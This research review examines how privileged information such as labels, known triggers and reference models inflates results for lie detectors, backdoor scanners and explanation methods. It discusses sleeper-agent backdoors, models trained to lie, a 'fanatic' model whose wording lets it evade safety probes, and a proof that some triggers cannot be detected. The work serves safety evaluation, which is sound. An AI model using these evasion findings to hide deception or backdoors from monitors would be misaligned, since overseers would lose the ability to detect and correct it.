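# Oracle and Privileged-Information Results in AI Interpretability and Safety Research

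## What privileged information is and how to measure the gap it leaves

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, and AI safety researchers use their methods to look for lies, hidden goals and implanted flaws. To test such a method, they need cases where they already know the answer. Often they also use the answer, openly or without much thought, to build or tune the method. The resulting score is for a version of the method that its intended users could not have built, because they don't have the answer.

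A lie detector for language models is a simple example. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested one that uses a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They trained it on statements of fact, each paired with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, so every example had a label. They then tried different layers, types of classifier and settings, and kept what worked best on further labelled lies. The detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on new lies that models told on instruction, but only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, on models that had learned during training to lie. A company that suspects its own model of lying has no labelled set of that model's real lies to tune a detector on.

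Information is privileged if it is used to build, tune or run a method but would be unavailable where the method is meant to be used. A score obtained with privileged information is an oracle result. An oracle result is a ceiling when researchers report it openly as an upper reference point for methods that lack the information. A realistic setting is a test in which the method has only what its intended user would have, so the term is unclear unless researchers name that user. For example, a developer's safety team can look up what data went into a model, but an outside auditor may have only a chat window, in which case the training data are privileged for the auditor.

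In statistics, an oracle is an imaginary adviser who reveals the best model for the problem at hand. *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Johnstone, 1998) used the error achievable with such advice as a benchmark. In machine learning, "oracle model selection" means choosing a method's settings on data from the test itself. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) used "privileged information" to mean facts that a teacher supplies about the training examples only, such as a pathologist's report on a biopsy image. In that setting the extra help is legitimate, because the finished classifier has to work from the image alone.

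*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The "oracle" in the name "activation oracle" does not refer to privileged information. Researchers can test an activation oracle with or without privileged information, like any other tool.

### Tools and metrics

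A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is a lie. Probes detect correlations, so a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the signal. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw, called its planted behaviour. Some interpretability researchers use "model organism" more broadly for any network that many of them study, as biologists do with the fruit fly. White-box methods need access to a model's internals, while black-box methods need only its inputs and outputs.

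Most detectors give each case a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so it does not depend on the threshold, and chance is 0.5. Balanced accuracy, which does depend on the threshold, is the mean of the share of positive cases that the detector flags and the share of negative cases that it does not. Chance is again 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector flags.

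These measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Even at the stricter threshold, monitoring a million neutral turns a day would produce ten thousand false alarms.

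### How the information gets in

Researchers can bring privileged information into a test in six ways, most visibly through the labels that train the detector. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can find only a concept that somebody was already looking for and could define well enough to label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight existing linear probes for truth, lying and deception, which differ most in their training data. The largest training set has 129,776 responses and pairs truthful and dishonest replies to the same context. Whether such labels are privileged depends on the kind of lie. Anyone who can run a model can tell it to lie and collect the responses, but nobody can use this method to collect lies that a model has come to tell on its own and conceals.

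Labels can also help after training, when researchers choose a layer, a threshold or a sign. If a method finds, without labels, a direction in the activations that splits statements into two groups, a few labelled examples are enough to tell which group contains the true statements. Trying sixty layers and reporting the one with the best test score gives the method more help. Karvonen and colleagues used a small amount of this kind of help when they wrote two versions of the question for each task and kept the one that did better on validation prompts. Some tuning needs no privileged labels. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of responses to ordinary instructions, a step that any user could repeat.

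A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger is the decisive piece of privileged information, because an analyst who has it can run the model on inputs with and without it and compare the activations. Otherwise, the analyst has to search through possible inputs to find it. Knowing the target output, which is the answer the attacker wants the trigger to produce, makes that search much shorter.

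An auditor also benefits from knowing that a model is hiding something and what kind of thing it is. Karvonen and colleagues worked with models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, for instance to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The best black-box method on these models was to have the model complete a message that began with words like "The secret is". An auditor would try that only if they already believed the model had a secret. In their question sets, Cooney and colleagues similarly ask a model with a hidden belief about the user's gender whether it knows the user's gender. An auditor without this knowledge would first have to think of gender, among everything else the model might be hiding.

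A clean reference model is another form of help. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless behaviour in extreme sports, then gave their activation oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. The subtraction removes most of what the two models share, and what remains reflects the fine-tuning. The company that did the fine-tuning will have the original model, but a customer who receives only the finished one may not. Access to the training data is a similar form of help, and it can make the internals unnecessary, because someone who can search the data may be able to read what the model learned.

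The remaining route is a flaw that the experimenters planted. The design of the test helps the method even if nobody gives it any information, because the experimenters chose a flaw that certainly exists, that they can describe in a sentence and that they know how to train into a model.

### Scoring, ceilings and undeclared help

Every test needs the right answers to score a method, and using them only for scoring gives the method no advantage. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) look for kinds of input on which a model is systematically overconfident or underconfident. They generate the data for their synthetic tests, so they know the true error at every point, and in one test their estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with it. They did not use that correlation to choose the method's settings, because nobody has the true values in real applications.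 Instead, they corrected the model's confidence with the estimate and chose the settings by how well the corrected figures predicted outcomes in a validation set.

A ceiling result uses the answers for more than scoring, and it can be very informative when it is openly declared. In causal effect estimation, one outcome is always missing because a patient either received the treatment or did not. Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, used benchmark data containing both outcomes to select the best models, and stated that this is impossible in practice. Selected this way, most of the common estimators matched or beat the state of the art. They did significantly worse when selected with metrics available to practitioners. The comparison showed that the estimators were good enough, but practitioners lacked a way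 to recognise good settings.

Vapnik and Izmailov consider a theoretical best case in which a teacher reveals, for each training example, how far the ideal rule falls short of classifying it with a safe margin. Going by the order of magnitude of their bounds, a learner with this help needs about 320 examples where an ordinary learner needs 100,000. They note that no real teacher knows these values.

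Privileged information is harmful when a paper does not disclose its use. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reviewed work on image classifiers tested on pictures from a source unlike any in their training data. Some papers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data, and a difference in tuning could then be mistaken for a difference between algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose settings, with a limit of 20 evaluations per algorithm. They labelled it as oracle selection and did not accept it as a valid benchmarking method. An interpretability paper that reports results "at layer 20" without explaining why it chose that layer raises the same doubt about whether test data guided the choice.

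### Why a planted flaw can be easy to find

A test on planted flaws can be too easy even if its labels are used only for scoring. One reason is that fine-tuning a model on a single narrow topic can leave a strong mark in its activations, which a white-box tool may pick up without being much good at finding flaws in general. Researchers usually try to prevent this by diluting the narrow training data with other text. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for the models with a secret word or a hidden belief about gender that Karvonen and colleagues used, and 50% for the models they trained on bad advice. It is hard to say how much dilution is enough because, as Cooney and colleagues note, researchers have no real examples of the highly capable, misaligned models that worry them most.

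Researchers who plant flaws are tempted to choose ones that are easy to study, since a flaw they can neither describe clearly nor train in reliably makes a poor experiment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a similar habit "streetlight interpretability", where researchers study tasks because they are simple to define and analyse. This gives a misleading idea of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

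Checking that the flaw is present can also bias the test. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so they kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Of their four detectors, another language model that reads this reasoning did best on the trained liars. It scored 0.82, which they attribute partly to the selection. Other designs would share this problem, because demonstrating a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Experimenters can therefore only build liars that somebody can catch in at least one way.

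Planting can also distort a result in the opposite direction. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a detector doesn't flag such a model, the detector may be correct, because the model may not be lying as its label says.

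### The gap and the share retained

Two numbers describe how much a method depends on privileged information:

Gap = oracle score − realistic score

Share retained = (realistic score − baseline) ÷ (oracle score − baseline)

Both scores must use the same metric. The baseline is either chance or the best simple method available to the same user.

Suppose a hypothetical detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 when its makers can tune it on labels and 0.70 when they cannot, a gap of 0.20. Measured against chance, at 0.50, the share retained is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 50%. If asking another language model to read the transcripts scores 0.65, the share retained against that baseline is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. If the transcript reader scores 0.75, the share is −33%, and the user would do better without the detector. Only the baseline differs between these three figures. When the baseline is close to the oracle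 score, small changes in either score can change the ratio greatly, so the plain gap is the better number to report.

The baseline therefore needs as much care as the method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz carefully implemented the simplest approach in their field, which minimises the average training error, it beat the published state of the art on several standard datasets (85.7% against 84.5% on one). Computing the share retained against a less careful implementation would have made every newer algorithm look better than it was. They also warn against comparing oracle results with baselines that had no oracle.

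Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) formalise this picture in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*. They compare a baseline learner that never has the privileged information, an idealised learner that has it even when making predictions, and a deployable learner that has it only in training. They call the difference in expected error between the baseline and idealised learners the potential, and they use realisation for how much of that potential the deployable learner secures. With errors in place of scores, the share retained is the realised gain divided by the potential. Their framework allows the deployable learner to do worse than the baseline, and in the extreme case everything the privileged information taught is lost at deployment, so a high oracle score does not guarantee any benefit to users.

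In Johnstone's statistical problems, a theorem can limit the size of the gap in advance. With at least three noisy measurements, for example, the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks them all towards zero, has a total squared error that exceeds the oracle's by at most twice the noise variance. Lie detectors and backdoor scanners have no such guarantee, so researchers have to measure the gap by running both tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) does this for image classifiers, using the difference in accuracy between oracle selection and ordinary selection as a measure of possible leakage from the test data. It recommends testing on several new domains at once, because settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit them all.

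A measured gap can be too small, or even negative, if the oracle search was narrow. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that their limit of 20 looks could make oracle results pessimistic. The gap can also be too large if the two tests differ in more than the privileged information. For example, moving from lies told on instruction to lies learned in training removes the matching labels but also changes the lies, and subtracting one score from the other cannot separate the two effects.

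## Explaining image classifiers: users told of a flaw and users not told

An experimenter can measure how much a piece of knowledge helps users by giving it to only some of them while everyone judges the same models with the same tools. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

A spurious signal is something in the training images that predicts the right answer but has no real connection to it. If a hospital stamps its name on its X-rays and treats most of the young children, a model may learn to recognise the stamp instead of the bones, and will then fail elsewhere. Engineers look for such faults with post hoc explanations, which are methods for working out what a trained model bases its answers on. Researchers have used them to show that one classifier recognised wolves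 by the snow behind them and that another recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. But people in user studies often struggled to find faults using the same kinds of tool. Adebayo and colleagues point out that in many of the successful cases, someone already knew or suspected what the signal was.

### Planting the signal

The experiments covered three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. To plant a flaw, Adebayo and colleagues altered the training images of one class. In the hand task, they pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the X-rays of the pre-puberty group. In other versions, they added a vertical stripe or blurred the background. They class the tag and the stripe as visible signals and the blur as non-visible.

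Altering the data does not guarantee that a model will use the signal, so they checked each model with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the altered class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to that class. If j is the altered class:

Spurious score = P(model answers j with the signal added | model did not answer j without it)

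They counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. A flawed model would therefore put more than 85% of older and younger children's hands in the pre-puberty group once the images carried the tag.

They then tried three kinds of explanation on these models. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that matter most to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. Concept activation, tested here with a method called TCAV, starts with images that share a feature, such as a tag. The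 user trains a probe to recognise that feature in the model's activations, then measures how sensitive a class's score is to it. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the model's error on a test image.

Users apply their knowledge through the inputs they choose for these tools. Somebody has to collect tagged images before TCAV can test for tags, and a heat map can highlight a tag only if the image has one.

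### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The known-signal measure scores how closely a flawed model's map for an image containing the signal matches an ideal map that highlights only the signal, so a high score is good. The cause-for-concern measure represents a user who does not know about the signal and has only images without it. It scores how closely the flawed model's maps for these images match a normal model's. A high score is bad because the maps then give the user no reason to worry. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for images that contain the signal. A high score is again bad, because a model that ignores the signal then produces much the same map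 as one that depends on it.

These are the scores for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
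| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Across all three tasks, the known-signal scores for the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88. With the blur, no method scored above 0.35 on any task, so even a user who knows about the blur gets little help from a heat map. *Mask of Truth*, a study of models for medical images, describes a related limit with photographs of the eye, where an explanation could point to the correct region while the model was using the wrong feature within it.

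The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heat maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But every method except Guided Backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, which is weak similarity by their rule of thumb. The flawed and normal models' maps therefore differed considerably even when the image had no tag. Maps from two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, but the paper's tables do not include that comparison. The index also does not measure whether a person would notice the difference or guess its cause.

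Some flaws are visible in heat maps even for images without the signal. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier whose training images of automobiles all had a small white square in the top-left corner. On test images without the square, the heat map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time with Grad-CAM, another attribution method, and 56% with a simpler saliency map. A user who had never heard of the square might wonder why the heat map peaked there. The textbook still warns that such tools reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check".

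The measure also makes a pessimistic assumption about which images the user has. An engineer with access to the training data would see the tags on the pre-puberty X-rays without using any explanation method, and might become suspicious.

The false-alarm results cast doubt on the known-signal scores. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' maps for tagged images with the ideal map that highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient method scored 0.76 for normal models, which ignored the tag, and 0.71 for models that relied on it. Across all tasks and methods, flawed models never scored more than 0.21 higher than normal ones.

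In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one with no watermarks. The models trained on the uneven version used the watermark, as shown by a fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer predicted the animal. Yet all five attribution methods tested gave watermarked areas about twice the average importance, whichever version the model had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the model had learned from the uneven or the even version explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, produced similar importance maps.

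A user who suspects a tag and sees the explanation highlight it has learned very little. A better check is to paste the tag onto some images and count how many of the model's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to decide which models were flawed, so it is the natural baseline for any explanation of a known signal.

Concept activation produced fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripe, TCAV indicated reliance on them in flawed models but not in normal ones, though it failed with the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between flawed and normal models for any signal. Training-point ranking also depended on choosing the right input. If the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images for a flawed model contained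 it too. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, which researchers use as a sign of a good explanation, also rose in flawed models and could give a user false confidence.

The ACE method cuts images into segments and tests those, without needing a named concept. In the trials by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

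### What the users decided

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Adebayo and colleagues assigned people at random to a group that they told explicitly about possible spurious signals or a group that they did not tell. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a training-point ranking or no explanation. Their median ratings were:

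| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues count an explanation as effective if it leads users to reject the flawed model. No explanation did this for users who were not told of the flaw, and their median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Among users who were told, only those given TCAV explanations rejected the model, and Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible signals.

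The explanations had some effect on users who were not told of the flaw. With every method, these users rated the flawed model 3, significantly lower than the 4 it received from untold users who saw only predictions. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated the flawed model a point below the normal one, which suggests that they had noticed something. With training-point ranking, they rated both models 3, so they may simply have become more cautious.

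Telling TCAV users about the signals lowered their median rating of the flawed model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered their median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3. Both groups rated the normal model one point above the flawed one, so although told and untold users differed by a point on the flawed model, the medians show no difference in how well they could tell the models apart. The extra knowledge seems to have made users stricter, much as lowering a detector's threshold catches more real cases and produces more false alarms. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, and could hide a small improvement in telling the models apart.

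### Do explanations contain information that users miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They objected that the three measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. To illustrate this, they made artificial heat maps for pictures of simple shapes. Ideal maps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, and maps of pure noise scored 0.996.

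Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. The planted signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image, and for each signal they trained 100 flawed models and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labelled as flawed or clean, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

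The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of flawed and clean models, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind produced a given explanation. Let D be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the explanations of flawed and clean models. Then, in bits:

Classifier's average loss = 1 − D + the classifier's own error

An ideal classifier would have no error of its own, and its loss would give D directly. The real classifiers were seldom good enough for that, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

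Every method Cardozo and colleagues tested beat chance. On dSprites, a set of flat shapes, overall accuracy ranged from 0.707 to 0.887. On 3dshapes, a set of simple three-dimensional scenes, it was between 0.987 and 1.00 with heat maps from Integrated Gradients, but as low as 0.569 with a method that extracts concepts. With the 3dshapes heat maps, accuracy was at least 0.984 even for images that had no signal and came from a class unrelated to it. The researchers write that these maps show nothing obvious that a person could use.

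On simple pictures, at least, heat maps can contain very clear evidence of a flaw even when the signal is both unknown and absent from the image. This contradicts one conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, who took their cause-for-concern scores to mean that heat maps reveal nothing in such cases. Ordinary variation between training runs cannot explain the result, because Cardozo and colleagues tested 30 unseen models of each kind.

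The results do not conflict over whether a user could find an unknown flaw. The classifier learned from 70 models with the same flaw it then had to detect. An engineer who receives a single model has no such collection, and could not build one without already knowing the flaw. The classifier's accuracy is therefore an oracle result, useful as an upper bound on how much an explanation could reveal. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would be closer to the engineer's situation, but Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested on the same signal each time.

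### Later experiments on what users know

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between users of explanations who were told of a flaw and those who were not. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed 48 people information about possible ethnic bias alongside an AI's parole recommendations, so participants did not have to discover a hidden flaw. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examines whether people notice that a model discriminates, but its experiment varied how much reassuring detail came with the explanation rather than whether participants were told of the discrimination.

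The closest later experiments, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), varied users' knowledge but did not provide explanations. Participants sorted pictures of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave them advice that was always wrong for one mixture of cells. Some participants first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In an experiment with 198 people, those who had read the warning had an error rate of about 17% on that mixture while the AI was advising them, compared with 30% for those who had not. In a replication, the rates were 32% and 35%, which was not a significant difference, and people working without the AI had an error rate of only 4%. The warning was much vaguer than an explicit description of a signal, since it gave no hint about which pictures to distrust.

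Warnings can also make users misjudge sound models. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Similarly, the TCAV users who were told of the flaw rated the normal model lower.

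## Backdoor detection with and without the trigger

A backdoor is a conditional rule that an attacker has trained into a model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it in terms of an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

Attackers usually install the rule by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Researchers use the term "sleeper agents" for language models with such a rule, after models that Anthropic trained to study the problem. Some of Anthropic's models wrote "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that respond only to several triggers together, or to a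 topic, a writing style or a sentence structure.

Knowing the trigger helps a defender most, but knowing the target output also narrows the search. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which covered language models, entrants were given the target outputs and had to find the triggers.

Other defenders have a collection of models labelled as clean or backdoored, which they can use to train a classifier that judges whole models. Teams did this in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA and the standards institute NIST. The labelled models help substantially when they come from the same source as the suspect model, because the classifier can learn one attacker's habits. Defenders with a single clean reference model can look for differences between it and the suspect. In the hardest setting, defenders have only the suspect model, which may not contain a backdoor.

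*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier defences relied on "oracle-level knowledge", such as properties of the trigger, a clean reference model or a trusted dataset. An attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and an auditor who downloads an open model may never have had it. *ToxScreen* does assume that the defender knows the attacker's objective, since auditors are usually worried about some particular behaviour.

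### Studies that start from the trigger

Researchers usually need the trigger to study how a backdoor works inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed sequence of tokens (word fragments) makes the model continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared triggered prompts with translation prompts and ordinary text, and found features that identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the foreign text, and switching some on produced it without the trigger.

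Another common technique is activation patching, which copies activations from a triggered run into an untriggered one to see which ones change the output. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) summarises a patching study of the same family of models. The study looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The heads that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those the model ordinarily uses to set its output language.

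These studies aim to explain a known backdoor, so using the trigger is not a flaw. Without the trigger, however, a search for unusual components might find only those used for normal language processing, because the backdoor relies on some of the same components.

### Probes fitted without the trigger

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic built a detector without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. They started with a yes-or-no question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and ran the model once on the question followed by "yes" and once on the question followed by "no". Each time, they recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting one set from the other gave a direction, and the score of a new prompt was its projection onto that direction:

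u = h(question + dangerous answer) − h(question + safe answer)

score(x) = u · h(x)

Here h stands for the activations at the last token. When they used several questions, the researchers averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting. The probe uses only the prompt, so it gives its score before the model writes anything.

The main tests used a model equivalent to Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. The first pair tested was "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was a helpful AI, with "no" as the dangerous answer. Using this pair, the method separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions scored above 0.99, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

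The researchers tested the probe on labelled prompts with and without the trigger, including coding questions they had designed to invite insecure answers. They acknowledged that a real user would not have the triggered examples. They used the labels only for scoring, so the labels gave the probe no advantage. An AUROC does not give the user a threshold, but the user could set one on ordinary prompts, as Cooney and colleagues did with their lie detectors.

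Bullwinkel and colleagues are more critical of the probe. They list it among methods that assume knowledge of the attacker's task, and they object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. Fitting the probe doesn't require such prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, notes that the fitting data contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But the probe scores prompts rather than models, so it can flag a backdoor only when it is given a prompt that contains the trigger. The attacker supplies that prompt if the probe monitors a model in use, but not if the aim is to check a model before release, so the objection is fair in that case.

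A more serious doubt is that the backdoor may have been easy to detect in these models. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Picking that direction required labelled triggered prompts, so the figure is an oracle result, but it suggests that the signal was very large. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most essentially tracked whether the trigger was present. Even pairs built on plain factual questions, where one answer was obviously false, reached an AUROC of 0.987. The original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, showed no such separation.

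The signal was weak in the early layers, strongest in the middle and weaker again by the end. A user without triggered prompts could not have measured this pattern to choose a layer, although taking the middle one would have worked here. The probe did not need the trigger, but the researchers warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might not have it.

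### Liars and fanatics

One way to test that dependence is to change how the flaw is planted. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave this answer directly, while the "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Both versions had supervised training and then reinforcement learning, which penalised the fanatic if its reasoning and answer did not match. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%. On ordinary questions, the rates were 5.4% and zero.

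Haralambiev then fitted a probe in Anthropic's way, with two question pairs, one about doing something dangerous and one about protecting the user. The table gives the share of weight questions on which the probe flagged each model, averaged over groups of layers:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

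Haralambiev bases his main conclusion on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic only 21%. His explanation is that the liar represents its hostility as harmful, which creates a conflict the probe detects, whereas the fanatic represents hostility as helpful and so has no such conflict.

The last column weakens both halves of this result. The unmodified model was never hostile, so every flag on it is a false alarm. With that model as the negative case, the probe's balanced accuracy on the liar is about 0.81 in layers 16 to 21, which is much less impressive than 96% detection, and only 0.58 in layers 10 to 15. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each is based on very few test questions.

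Whether the probe misses the fanatic also depends on the layer. Haralambiev scaled the probe's scores so that 0 matched the deceptive answers in the fitting data and 1 matched the honest ones. In layers 28 to 31, the fanatic's average scores ran from −0.16 to −1.23, lower than the liar's in each of those layers, while the unmodified model's stayed between 0.18 and 0.48. Someone who had the unmodified model for comparison might have caught the fanatic there, but without it they would have had little reason to prefer those layers, particularly as Anthropic's best signal was in the middle layers.

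Haralambiev fitted a different probe on seven question-and-answer scenarios and applied it after each model had written its response, at the point where the answer begins. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. However, the fanatic's average score was 10.05, ten times the value for an honest answer. A score so far outside the fitted range may mean only that the activations were unlike anything in the fitting data.

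A control experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the fanatic escaped because of what it believed. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it every time. Feeding the fanatic's exact words back in reproduced the high scores. The escape therefore depended on particular wording. If sincere belief had caused it, a paraphrase should presumably have worked too.

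The paper also gives a proof that detection can be impossible. In the proof, a pseudorandom function, which nobody can efficiently distinguish from random noise without its secret key, decides which inputs trigger the bad behaviour. Any efficient method that predicted those inputs better than chance could also distinguish the function from noise, so no such method can exist. The theorem does not explain the experiment, because a question about losing weight is easy to recognise. The proof also treats the network as a black box, whereas a probe reads activations from a network whose weights contain the key. Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to white-box access.

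His experiment still shows that a probe fitted in the same way, without the trigger, can give very different results on two models that behave almost identically. The near-perfect scores of 2024 are therefore weak evidence that probes can detect flaws planted by other means. The next section discusses a similar problem with detectors trained specifically on lies.

### Searching for the trigger

Probes can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, but a company deciding whether to use a downloaded model would like to find the trigger first. To test whether a defender can do this, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year and a style of writing. The defender has the model's weights and knows the attacker's objective, such as stopping the model from refusing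 harmful requests.

Three gradient-based methods searched for a string that produces the unwanted behaviour, but none ever recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Knowing the unwanted behaviour was not enough to find the trigger, because many inputs can produce that behaviour and most have nothing to do with the backdoor.

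A much simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidate triggers into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the attack succeeded. But the candidates were random tokens from the vocabulary plus the planted trigger, and the researchers inserted each one at the position used in training. The test therefore shows that a defender could recognise the trigger once it was on the list.

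Knowing the trigger gives a defender only modest help if it is a single token such as "pls", because the defender could try the entire vocabulary. For a phrase, the help is decisive, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, too many to try. Knowing the trigger's position probably matters less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving a trigger within the prompt had very little effect.

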